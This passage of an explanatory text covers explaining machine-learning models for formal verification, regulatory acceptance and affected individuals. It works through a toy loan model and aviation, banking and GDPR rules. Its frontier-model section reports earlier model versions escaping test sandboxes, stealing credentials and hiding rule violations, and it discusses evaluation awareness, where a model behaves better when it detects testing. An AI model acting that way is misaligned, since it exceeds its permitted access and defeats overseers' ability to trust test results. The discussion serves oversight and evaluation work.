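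A global property concerns every possible input. For example, the loan model never refuses anyone who owes no more than they earn. A short proof shows this for infinitely many applicants. For these applicants, d − i is at most 0 and r is at most 1, so h is at most 1 and the score is at least 0.

"Region never changes a decision" is also a claim about every applicant, but it is false, as applicant B shows. A verifier could look for a counterexample by running two copies of the model with the same income and debt, one with the region flag on and one with it off. Region makes no difference for about 78% of possible combinations of income and debt, so an analyst could prove the claim in many neighbourhoods without discovering that it fails elsewhere.

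### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are. If S is a set of features and x is the input, then S is a sufficient reason when

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z,

where the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take theirs from z.

A's income and debt together are a sufficient reason for approval. With i = 3 and d = 1, the sum d − i + r is −2 or −1, depending on region. Both are below the limit of 1, so region is provably irrelevant to A. Income and debt are both necessary, because if A still earned 3 but owed 4, or still owed 1 but earned nothing, the sum would be 2 and the model would refuse. LIME couldn't distinguish region from income and debt, because it gave all three of A's inputs a coefficient of zero.

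The only sufficient reason for B's refusal is all three inputs together, because changing B's region, income or debt alone can lead to approval.

The guarantee depends on the range of inputs that the analyst allows. An income of 4 is a sufficient reason for approval by itself, because no applicant can owe more than 4. If the lender started accepting applicants with debts of 5, that income would no longer be sufficient, even though the model hadn't changed.

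Some sufficient reasons apply to many people. For example, "an income of 4 guarantees approval" holds for everyone who earns 4. *Why this and not that?* (2025) distinguishes this conditional kind of "global" explanation, which covers every input that meets the condition, from an explanation of the whole classifier. A set of conditional explanations can prove a property of the whole model only if together they cover every possible input, as the four rules in the loan model's rule list do.

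*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is sufficient for every input. If region never changed a decision, income and debt would be such a set. They are sufficient for A but not for B, so a proof about A's prediction does not establish that region is irrelevant throughout the model. The loan model's only global sufficient reason is the set of all three features.

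Bassan and colleagues also prove that every feature is either necessary for at least one input or redundant for all of them. One applicant like B is therefore enough to show that a model uses region. Counterfactual explanations are more useful for verification than feature attributions because a single counterfactual, such as "the model would have approved B outside the region", disproves the specification. Failing to find such a case doesn't prove that the model meets the specification unless the search was exhaustive.

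### How hard are these explanations to find?

Bassan and colleagues compared how much computation it takes to answer questions about single predictions and about whole models. They studied linear classifiers, neural networks and a generalisation of decision trees, mostly with inputs that are either 0 or 1, though many of the results also hold for other numbers.

In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. "Hard" problems are complete for the classes NP or coNP, and almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case. "Harder" problems would probably remain difficult even for someone who could solve the hard ones instantly. "Hardest" problems involve counting all the solutions.

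| Question | Linear, one prediction | Linear, whole model | Tree, one prediction | Tree, whole model | Network, one prediction | Network, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | fast | hard | fast | fast | hard | hard |
| How small can a sufficient set be? | fast | hard | hard | fast | harder | hard |
| Is this feature redundant? | hard | hard | hard | fast | harder | hard |
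| Is this feature necessary? | fast | fast | fast | fast | fast | hard |
| How often does fixing this set preserve the prediction? | hardest | hardest | fast | fast | hardest | hardest |

Even linear models, which are often considered transparent, can be hard to explain as a whole. For one prediction, a program can multiply each input by its weight, rank the contributions and keep adding the largest to the explanation until the remaining inputs can't reverse the decision. For the whole model, a feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other inputs brings the score close enough to the threshold. In the worst case, finding such a combination is as hard as the subset-sum problem of determining whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

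For trees and networks, finding the smallest sufficient set is easier for the whole model than for one prediction. With n features, a single prediction can have roughly 2ⁿ/√n minimal sufficient reasons, meaning sufficient sets from which no feature can be dropped, and they can differ in size. A whole model has exactly one, so a program can find it by starting with all the features and dropping, in any order, each one that the rest can do without. For a network, each step requires a hard calculation, but there are only n steps.

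An explanation that is easier to compute isn't necessarily more useful. The global sufficient reason has to include every feature that matters for at least one input, which may be nearly all of them. For the loan model it includes all three features, so it doesn't show which applicants are affected by region.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax the definition to allow smaller explanations. For one prediction, they require only that fixing the features in S preserves the prediction with probability at least δ when the other features vary as they do in the data. For the whole model, they average this probability over all inputs:

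E_x[ Pr_z( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ] ≥ δ

If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a program can provably find a minimal explanation of this averaged kind quickly for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. The corresponding problem for a single prediction remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

Averaging helps because fixing more features can never lower the average, though it can lower the probability for one person. Suppose the data contain three applicants like A, two like B, and five from outside their region whom the model approves. A random member of this group gets the same decision as A with probability 0.8. Fixing the region lowers that probability to 0.6 but raises the average over all ten applicants from 0.68 to 0.76. A program can therefore discard features one at a time and stop when every further removal would take the average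 below δ.

However, the guarantee now covers only the dataset. If all applicants among the ten with the same income and debt get the same decision, income and debt together reach an average of 1. They would then count as a perfect explanation without region, even though changing B's region would reverse the refusal. This result makes it practical to summarise a model's behaviour on known cases, but verifying that region never matters still requires considering applicants who aren't in the data.

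### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Sufficient reasons describe how outputs depend on inputs. An explanation of a model's internal mechanism can support verification by reducing the number of cases that a proof has to check. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers, each trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

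The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impractical for longer inputs or a larger range of numbers.

Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models operate. Each has a single attention head, which gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof based on this understanding combines a program that calculates a lower limit on accuracy from the weights with a mathematical argument that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

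One of the shorter proofs relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To show that a model handles the sequence 5, 3, 9, 7 correctly, the proof only has to check simpler sequences that have 9 as the largest number, 7 as the last, and at most one of 5 and 3. Many sequences share the same simpler ones, so this leaves far fewer cases to check. Other proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations. A proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

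| Proof | Operations required | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Approximate one part of the model crudely | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Beyond that, even small savings in computation lower the guarantee substantially. The true accuracy is the same in every row, so a low guarantee reflects a weak proof.

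The loan model shows how worst-case assumptions can make a proof fail. Suppose someone wants to prove that the model never refuses people who owe no more than they earn, but sets separate limits on debt and income. Those limits allow a debt of 4 with an income of 0, so d − i + r could be as high as 5, and the proof fails. It succeeds if d − i is treated as a single quantity that is never above zero.

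The refinement in the table deals with a similar problem. The proof needs the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but checking every combination of x, y and z would take too long. Finding the lowest values of f and g separately is quick, but it allows y to be one number in f and another in g. If g depends mainly on y, it is better to move its average over z, written ḡ(y), into the first term:

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)]

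The last term is then small. Choosing this step requires knowing how the parts of the model behave, and it doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations tend to give tighter proofs of the same length. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. The closer this was to true for a model, the higher the accuracy they could guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations of mechanisms, since a tight limit is evidence that the explanation is accurate and a short proof is evidence that it is simple. Both measures are needed because running the model on every input gives the tightest possible limit without simplifying anything, and a proof can be short simply because it is empty.

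A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy covers the whole input space but doesn't show which inputs the model gets right. Similarly, a correct proof that region makes no difference for at least 78% of possible combinations of income and debt wouldn't show whether region made a difference to B's loan refusal.

### Attempts to reach larger models

Approximations are a serious obstacle to verifying larger models. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each matrix behind the attention pattern and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the proof guaranteed nothing, although the actual errors were small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

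In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later applied the approach to small networks that learn an abstract kind of arithmetic. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of those networks gave a tighter guarantee without a longer proof.

People had to write all of these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to generate them from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. If ε_l is the largest possible error at layer l, then

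ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_{l−1} + t_l

where K_l is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and t_l is the new error from describing the layer's calculation in terms of features. If each layer could double an error, an initial error of 0.01 would exceed 10 after ten layers.

For this reason, the method gives informative limits for some individual layers but not for a whole model, even one with only 33 million parameters. Part of t_l comes from features that affect the same neuron, and training can reduce this part. The strongest feature normally accounts for about 30% of a neuron's total feature input. A penalty on interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Training can therefore make explanations easier to use in proofs, but automatic proofs for whole language models remain a theoretical possibility.

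Verifiers can also check the explanation itself, as Hadad and colleagues showed for circuits in image classifiers. They joined each circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then used a verifier to check whether the two outputs stay close throughout a neighbourhood of the chosen pictures. Circuits selected using only sampled inputs passed in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits selected with the verifier always passed and were only slightly larger. But on one set of small photographs, finding a circuit took about 50 minutes with the verifier and a fraction of a second without it, and verifiers can't yet handle the largest models.

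A proven circuit may still contain unnecessary components, because adding a component can break an explanation that worked. Without any of the three weights in the formula for h, the loan model still gives A the correct score of 1, but adding back only the debt weight lowers the score to 0. Hadad and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, adding a component can't break a circuit that passes a stricter test, which varies both the inputs and the activations of the components outside the circuit. A program that removes components one by one will then end with a circuit from which nothing more can be removed.

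In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied this kind of proof to language models. They calculated how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from GPT-2's activations when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. At an early layer, the largest error in any one activation was provably below 1 for a typical sentence, about as much as the synonyms themselves can change the activations. The proven bounds were larger in later layers. Deliberate searches also found larger errors there, so the increase wasn't just a weakness of the proofs.

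Retraining the autoencoder at one layer with the verifier's limits in mind reduced the provable error by about 90%. But of the 20 features most active on the original sentence, only two or three were certain to stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff think this is partly because GPT-2 itself is unstable, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

Each of their guarantees covers only a single layer and the neighbourhood of one sentence. To prove something about the whole model near that sentence, they would need to show that every possible output of one layer falls within the range they checked for the next. The checked ranges are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at the layer they retrained.

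### Hypotheses about components

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* proposes explaining a whole model through claims that people can check separately. It represents the model as a network of calculations and attaches a hypothesis to each part, with supporting evidence. Further hypotheses describe how the parts combine. A model counts as explained once valid hypotheses cover every part and every combination.

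For the loan model, one hypothesis could be that h is debt minus income, plus 1 for people from the region, with negative results set to zero. The evidence for this hypothesis is the formula. Another could be that the score is 1 minus h, and that the model approves scores of at least zero. Together, the two hypotheses cover the whole model and are enough to prove that it never refuses anyone whose debt is no more than their income.

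The paper demonstrates the method on PREDICT, a model that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate patients' five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The explanation consists of 12 hypotheses about individual predictors, four about groups of predictors and one about the model as a whole. One hypothesis is that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%. Because age interacts with diabetes and blood pressure in the model, the effect of a year varies between patients, and the hypotheses about combinations of predictors have to account for that.

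These hypotheses don't always provide formal verification. The paper accepts any evidence that the intended audience considers adequate, including experiments such as removing a component or intervening on a latent variable. It acknowledges that unusual inputs might reveal behaviour the experiments missed. The label "debt strain" for h could pass an experiment on applicants from outside the region, so a verifier should rely on a hypothesis only as far as the evidence supports it.

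Whether the approach scales depends mostly on how the explained parts combine. In a linear model with 10,000 inputs, each weight is easy to explain, but knowing that all 10,000 contributions add up would help hardly anyone understand the model. The paper suggests sorting the inputs into meaningful groups, but such groups may not exist. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed had about 10,000 active pieces, which interact in much more complicated ways than addition.

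The paper is more pessimistic about densely connected neural networks. Even one with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and therefore 2³³⁶ sets of connections that someone might try to explain. But a huge number of candidates doesn't make a search impossible. A model with 336 features has just as many possible sets of features, yet a program can find its global sufficient reason in 336 steps. Parameter decomposition also looks for meaningful parts without trying every combination. The stronger reason for doubt is that nobody has yet found a complete and accurate set of parts for a large network. The paper also concedes that writing and checking the hypotheses is slow, and that no tools exist to make it easier.

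However, a proof may not need a complete explanation. Suppose the loan model had another component that nobody understood, but a verifier could show that it never changes d − i + r by more than 0.2. The lender could still prove that the model approves everyone whose debt is at least 0.2 below their income. For people whose debt is closer to their income, the lender would have to explain the component or find a tighter limit on its effect.

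## What do acceptance tests need explained?

A model can meet its specification and still be unfit for use. The loan model provably never refuses anyone whose debts are within their income, but a regulator might reject it for penalising people from one region. Acceptance testing therefore requires someone to judge whether the specification covers everything that matters and whether the model suits its intended use.

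The person who decides whether to accept a model is usually not its developer. A regulator, a buyer or a release board may have to judge the model without seeing its weights or training data. Most of their evidence often comes from test results. An explanation is worth asking for only if it could change their decision.

### Assurance cases

In safety-critical industries, developers often present their evidence as an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It divides one overall claim into narrower claims and gives evidence for each. Part of an assurance case for the loan model might look like this:

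| Claim | Evidence | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Most borrowers repay | Repayment records | Nothing |
| Region never changes a decision | Decisions on pairs of applicants who differ only in region | Whole-model behaviour |
| Every weight has a good reason | The weights and the developer's records | Parameters, and the choices behind them |
| Loan officers can spot a wrongly recorded application | A trial with loan officers | Single predictions |

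Applicant B disproves the claim about region, and an approver can discover this by running the model, without access to the weights. To find out whether the region weight corrects for something like the housing allowance, an approver would need information from the developer or data about applicants.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, argue that explanations of a model have to lead back to decisions that people made while developing it. For example, the developer of a self-driving car may accept many false alarms about pedestrians to miss fewer real pedestrians. An explanation method can show the consequences of this trade-off, but only the developer can justify it. McDermid and colleagues also want developers to explain how they prepared the training data, including whether it covers every type of road junction in the country where the car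 will drive. So an approver may need explanations of things other than parameters, latent variables or predictions.

### Explanations for different audiences

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It lists objectives separately for groups including developers, users, auditors, evaluators, regulators and the people a system affects. A developer may want to find bugs, while a company that provides an AI service may need to show that it complies with the law. The specification classifies explanation needs by the audience's expertise and by the scope, completeness and depth of the information, and describes methods that might meet those needs.

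The specification also distinguishes evaluating an explanation tool from using the tool to help evaluate the AI system. Approvers need to do both. If a lender buys loan software that displays reasons for each refusal, the lender should check that the reasons are accurate before using them to judge the model.

A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC (2025) specification distinguishes two kinds of reason. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision. A justification is information that would be enough to choose the decision, whether or not the system used it. "B's debt exceeds B's income" could justify a refusal by a cautious lender. But the loan model would have approved B outside the region, so a rationale has to mention the region flag. The draft accepts either kind as an explanation if people can understand it. An approver who wants to know how a model works should therefore ask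 for rationales, because a developer could give a reasonable justification for every refusal without revealing that the model uses region.

The draft discusses "excessive persuasion" among the risks of explanations. This risk is particularly serious in acceptance testing, because whoever submits a model wants it approved. McDermid and colleagues similarly warn that people will place unjustified trust in a system if its developers present an explanation as more rigorous and complete than it is.

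### Aviation

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* on behalf of a group of certification and AI experts from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales. They give two safety reasons for explaining a model during certification. An explanation can give the certifying authority confidence in the design and help the people who will operate the system.

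To be confident in a design, an authority would need a precise and correct account of how the model behaves. Delseny and colleagues say there is no guarantee that anyone can produce one, and that concrete ways to prove an explanation correct are still lacking. They leave open how far certification needs explanations. They also note that a sufficiently complete causal explanation of a neural network could replace the network. This is a good reason not to demand complete explanations, but a partial one may be enough for a particular claim. For example, an authority might only need to know that a runway detector doesn't depend on the colour of nearby vehicles.

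The explanation an operator needs depends on the task. A doctor reviewing a model's diagnosis needs its reasons to decide whether to agree, and has time to consider them. A driver supervising an automated car mainly needs to know which object on the road caused the car's latest decision. If a system hands over control in an emergency, the operator has to understand the situation, why the system can't handle it and what to do next. Delseny and colleagues think that explaining the model's internal logic at that moment could be counterproductive, because the explanation would take time to absorb.

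The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction in guidance published in March 2024. "Development and post-operation explainability" covers the needs of engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and "operational explainability" covers those of pilots, air traffic controllers and other users. EASA expects the company applying for approval to identify everyone who needs an explanation, record what they need it for, and choose suitable methods. The company must also make clear whether it is explaining the model itself or one of its outputs.

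The need for explanations during operation depends on how people and the system share the work:

| EASA level | Example | Explanation for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improved display of nearby air traffic | No more than for existing systems |
| 1B | Assistant that suggests a diversion route | Enough to support the pilot's decision |
| 2A | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Enough for the pilot and system to cooperate |
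| 2B | Virtual co-pilot | Enough for them to discuss and agree on a plan |
| 3A | Drones that one person supervises remotely | Enough for the person to override a decision |
| 3B | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no operator |

By contrast, EASA expects developers and certifiers to need explanations at every level of automation, with the amount of detail depending mainly on how critical the system is. The certifiers of a fully autonomous aircraft therefore still need an explanation, even though there is no one on board to receive one.

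According to EASA, explanations for developers and certifiers should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias and provide evidence that there is no unintended behaviour. For image-recognition networks, EASA suggests methods such as finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of the network, which it classes as explaining the model, and heatmaps, which it classes as explaining an output. It has no separate category for latent variables. The goal of showing that there is no unintended behaviour is the hardest to achieve because it covers all the inputs the system might receive. Heatmaps of a few hundred pictures can reveal unintended behaviour but can't rule it out.

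Several of EASA's other objectives for explainability don't involve explaining why a model produced an output. The system should report a confidence level for its outputs, check that its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for, and record data for accident investigators. A pilot can use the confidence level to judge how far to trust a warning, which may well be more useful in the cockpit than knowing what caused the warning.

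EASA does not accept explanations as a substitute for testing. It first requires "learning assurance", which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model works well enough on new data and under difficult conditions. Without this assurance, EASA considers explainability impractical. It also recognises that developers may not be able to open the black box far enough, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. Initially, it will not accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components.

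These rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new version of its guidance, extended to Level 3 and more AI techniques, and invited comments until 12 August. In a paper presented to a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described both texts as proposals.

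In the same paper, EASA suggests a rule for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If a company relies on the output without such a check, the tool should qualify at a level that matches the risk. For example, a company that uses AI to search maintenance records for cracked parts could have an engineer inspect each part the tool flags. But these inspections would not reveal cracks the tool missed, so the company would also have to inspect the other parts before it could do without evidence about the tool.

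### Banking

In US banking, the first people to judge a model usually work for the bank that wants to use it. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026. It replaces the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, according to the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). One of the other regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued the same guidance through its *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) and withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

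The regulators recommend "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically and have enough independence and influence to get it changed. These experts normally validate the model before the bank first uses it. They assess its conceptual soundness, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and plan how to monitor it afterwards.

Assessing a model's conceptual soundness means examining its design, its construction and the tests its developers ran. For some models this may include the underlying theory, but for others the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. An explanation is therefore one way to support a model's soundness, but the guidance doesn't specify whether the explanation should target parameters, latent variables or predictions.

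The guidance isn't binding and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The loan model might fall outside the guidance if the lender had guessed the weights, but within it if an economist had estimated the same weights from repayment records.

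A lender can compare a model's outputs with repayments only for people who received loans. Among applicants whose debt exceeds their income by up to 1, the loan model lends only to those from outside the region, so the repayment records contain nobody from the region with debts above their income. The results could therefore look excellent even if people like B would have repaid just as reliably as the borrowers the model accepted.

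A validator who reads the weights will notice the penalty for region, which the outcomes can't show, and can ask for the reason. Running the model on pairs of applicants would reveal it too. To find out whether the penalty is justified, the lender could compare borrowers from inside and outside the region whose debts don't exceed their incomes, although the result might not apply to people with larger debts. The lender could test this more directly by lending to a small random sample of the people the model refuses because of region and seeing how many repay.

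Banks often buy models from companies that don't disclose their code, data or methods. The Federal Reserve still recommends that a bank understand such a model's design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance. If a vendor sold the loan model without revealing its formula, a validator could work out the approval rule by trying enough combinations of income, debt and region. But the validator would still have to ask the vendor why it had included region.

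The 2026 guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. The regulators leave banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this gap, particularly for agents. A bank that wants a language model to assess loan applications therefore can't use the guidance to determine what explanation would be good enough.

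### Frontier language models

The company that develops one of the most advanced language models often also decides whether to release it. Outsiders may have to rely on the model's system card, a report on its abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included an examination of the model's latent variables.

Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods. They used gradients to estimate which features influenced the model's behaviour. Some features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

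These features helped the researchers interpret some serious incidents in which earlier versions of the model had escaped from restricted test environments, stolen login credentials and covered up rule violations. *Overview*, another summary of the card, reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such behaviour. If the features' labels are accurate, this is evidence that the cover-ups weren't simply accidents.

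Anthropic also looked for evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test. A model may do this without saying so in its written reasoning. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the researchers searched the activations for this awareness and then suppressed it to see whether the model's behaviour changed. A probe alone could not show whether the awareness affects behaviour.

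Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, rather than making it generally available. It attributed this decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. *Overview* specifies that the reason was the model's cybersecurity ability, not a requirement of Anthropic's policy for managing severe risks. The model had solved every problem in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skills, and scored 0.83 on another, CyberGym. *Claude Mythos the System Card*, a commentary on the decision, argues that a public release would have given attackers unknown flaws in nearly all major software.

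Behavioural tests were therefore enough to justify withholding the model from the public. The model would have been just as good at hacking if the sparse autoencoder had revealed nothing worrying, so the findings about latent variables probably had no effect on that decision. They may have mattered more for the decision to give partners access, but the published reasons don't show this. Anthropic said it would use the findings in the card to inform later releases, and the card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, includes the same kind of analysis.

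The internal examination could also change how much people trust the other tests. *Overview* reports that Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.8% of cases, compared with 25% for a model two generations earlier. If the model behaves better when its activations represent the situation as a test, the true rate in ordinary use could be higher. An approver who knows how evaluation awareness affects behaviour can better judge what the 0.8% means.

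### Is rigorous testing enough?

Doctors prescribe many medicines without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown they help patients. Some researchers think AI should be judged the same way. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue against requiring explanations for medical AI and in favour of thorough validation, including on data from other places.

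One of their objections is that doctors have to guess what an explanation means. A heatmap may highlight part of a chest X-ray that shows signs of pneumonia, but the model could have used something else in the same area. A doctor may assume that the model relied on the signs of disease because that is what a doctor would do. The people who acted as quality testers for Adebayo and colleagues also recommended some faulty image classifiers despite seeing heatmaps, so adding heatmaps to an approval process may not be enough to catch bad models.

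Testing can expose a fault without explaining it. The arthritis model that relied on a hospital's tag might do very well on that hospital's X-rays and badly on X-rays from another hospital. A regulator who saw both results could refuse approval without knowing about the tag.

This argument works best when failures are common enough to show up in tests. If a model fails on a proportion p of cases, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p cases without a failure, or about 3,000 for a limit of one in a thousand. Showing at the same confidence that an aircraft system fails at most once in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. No one can run such a test before approval, so the authority has to rely partly on other evidence, such as the design,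 formal proofs or backup systems.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those the model will process in use. Delseny and colleagues doubt that developers can always ensure this, especially for a system that must recognise objects in an open environment. If the test cases differ from those in use, testing more cases from the same source wouldn't correct the mismatch.

Evaluation awareness creates a further problem that medicines don't have. Suppose a language model does something harmful in one out of 100 cases, but never when its activations represent the case as a test. If they represent 99% of test cases this way, the model will fail only one test in 10,000 on average, and will have about a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If it did, the tester would conclude that the failure rate was probably below one in 1,000, when in ordinary use it was one in 100. More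 realistic tests would help, and so would a reliable way to detect evaluation awareness in the activations.

Tests alone are weak in cases like these, which is a reason for regulators to understand a model's mechanism before approving it. But they can do that only if somebody can explain the mechanism accurately, and the best methods for large networks still leave out a lot. A regulator that approved a model because of a persuasive but incomplete explanation might be worse off than one that relied on tests. Requiring a complete explanation would currently exclude most large neural networks, including some that might save lives.

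McDermid and colleagues take the more moderate position that explanations contribute to justified confidence in a system alongside other evidence. This seems right, because explanations can help an approver choose better tests. If several heatmaps highlight the corner of an X-ray, a regulator can cover the corner and see whether the diagnosis changes. Approval then depends on the test result, so it doesn't matter if the heatmaps were hard to interpret.

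If neither tests nor explanations provide enough evidence, the approver can restrict a model's use instead of rejecting it. EASA keeps machine learning out of the most critical components for now, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. US banking regulators suggest limits on use or closer monitoring if a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete.

Limited use also produces new evidence, but only about the cases the limits allow. A lender that tried the loan model for a year on applicants from outside the region would learn whether those borrowers repay, but not how the model treats people like B.

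## What should be explained to the people a decision affects?

Approvers judge a model by how it treats everyone who might apply, but applicant B is concerned with one refusal. A single prediction is therefore the natural target of an explanation for B, and for the loan officer who has to confirm or overturn it. A prediction can have many correct explanations, and the one B needs depends on whether B wants to get a loan next time or challenge this refusal.

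### Advice and objections

B can act on the explanation "If your debt had been 0.5 lower, the model would have approved the loan" by paying off 0.5 and applying again. B has little to object to in it, because lenders have good reason to care about debt. "If you had lived outside the region, the model would have approved the loan" is poor advice, since few people will move house to get a loan, but it could be B's best ground for an objection.

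The contrast is even clearer with age. Suppose a model rejects a 62-year-old whom it would have approved at 50. Advice has to leave age out, because the applicant can't change it. But if the lender never mentions age, the applicant won't find out that they may have grounds to claim discrimination. Many programs that search for counterfactuals can be restricted to changes a person could make. This is sensible for advice, but it hides the characteristics that people can't change and often have most reason to complain about.

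Advice also has to work when someone follows it. If the region flag corrects for the housing allowance described earlier, B would lose the allowance by moving away and still be refused the loan. But B could object to the flag, because it changed the result of the model's calculation.

Advice can go out of date too. B might take a year to pay off 0.5, and by then the lender might have lowered the limit on d − i + r from 1 to 0.8. B's total would be 1, so the model would reject B again. The lender could avoid this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, or by recommending a reduction of 0.7 to leave a margin.

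B may need different information to object to the decision. If a clerk recorded the wrong region, B needs to see the recorded inputs. If B starts a better-paid job next month, it helps to know that the model considered only present income. If B wants to argue that the lender treats the whole region unfairly, B needs an explanation of how the whole model behaves, such as its general approval rule, because one counterfactual about B can't show how the model treats other people there.

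### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some decisions about them. The right applies when a computer makes the decision without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The most detailed ruling on what the phrase means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

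A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court asked what explanation she was entitled to. The court's expert thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

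The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

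The target is therefore a particular result, but the company must also give some information about the general logic. The Court said the right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced, and that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. If B's lender mentioned only the 0.5 of debt, B wouldn't know that the lender had also used region, so the explanation would probably fall short. The lender could meet both requirements by stating the approval rule in plain words and applying it to B's figures.

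The Court based its interpretation on the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. That purpose is a reason to include factors such as region and age, even though they are useless as advice. A lender can also give advice.

CK also wanted to check whether the information was true. The Court said that people can verify their personal data through a separate part of the same right of access. B could use that part to find out which region the lender had recorded. The Court also said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the assessment that led to the refusal and the favourable one it had disclosed.

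Companies can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling their model a trade secret. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the affected person may see. The authority or court might therefore examine the model's parameters while the affected person receives only a counterfactual and a description of the rule.

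### The AI Act

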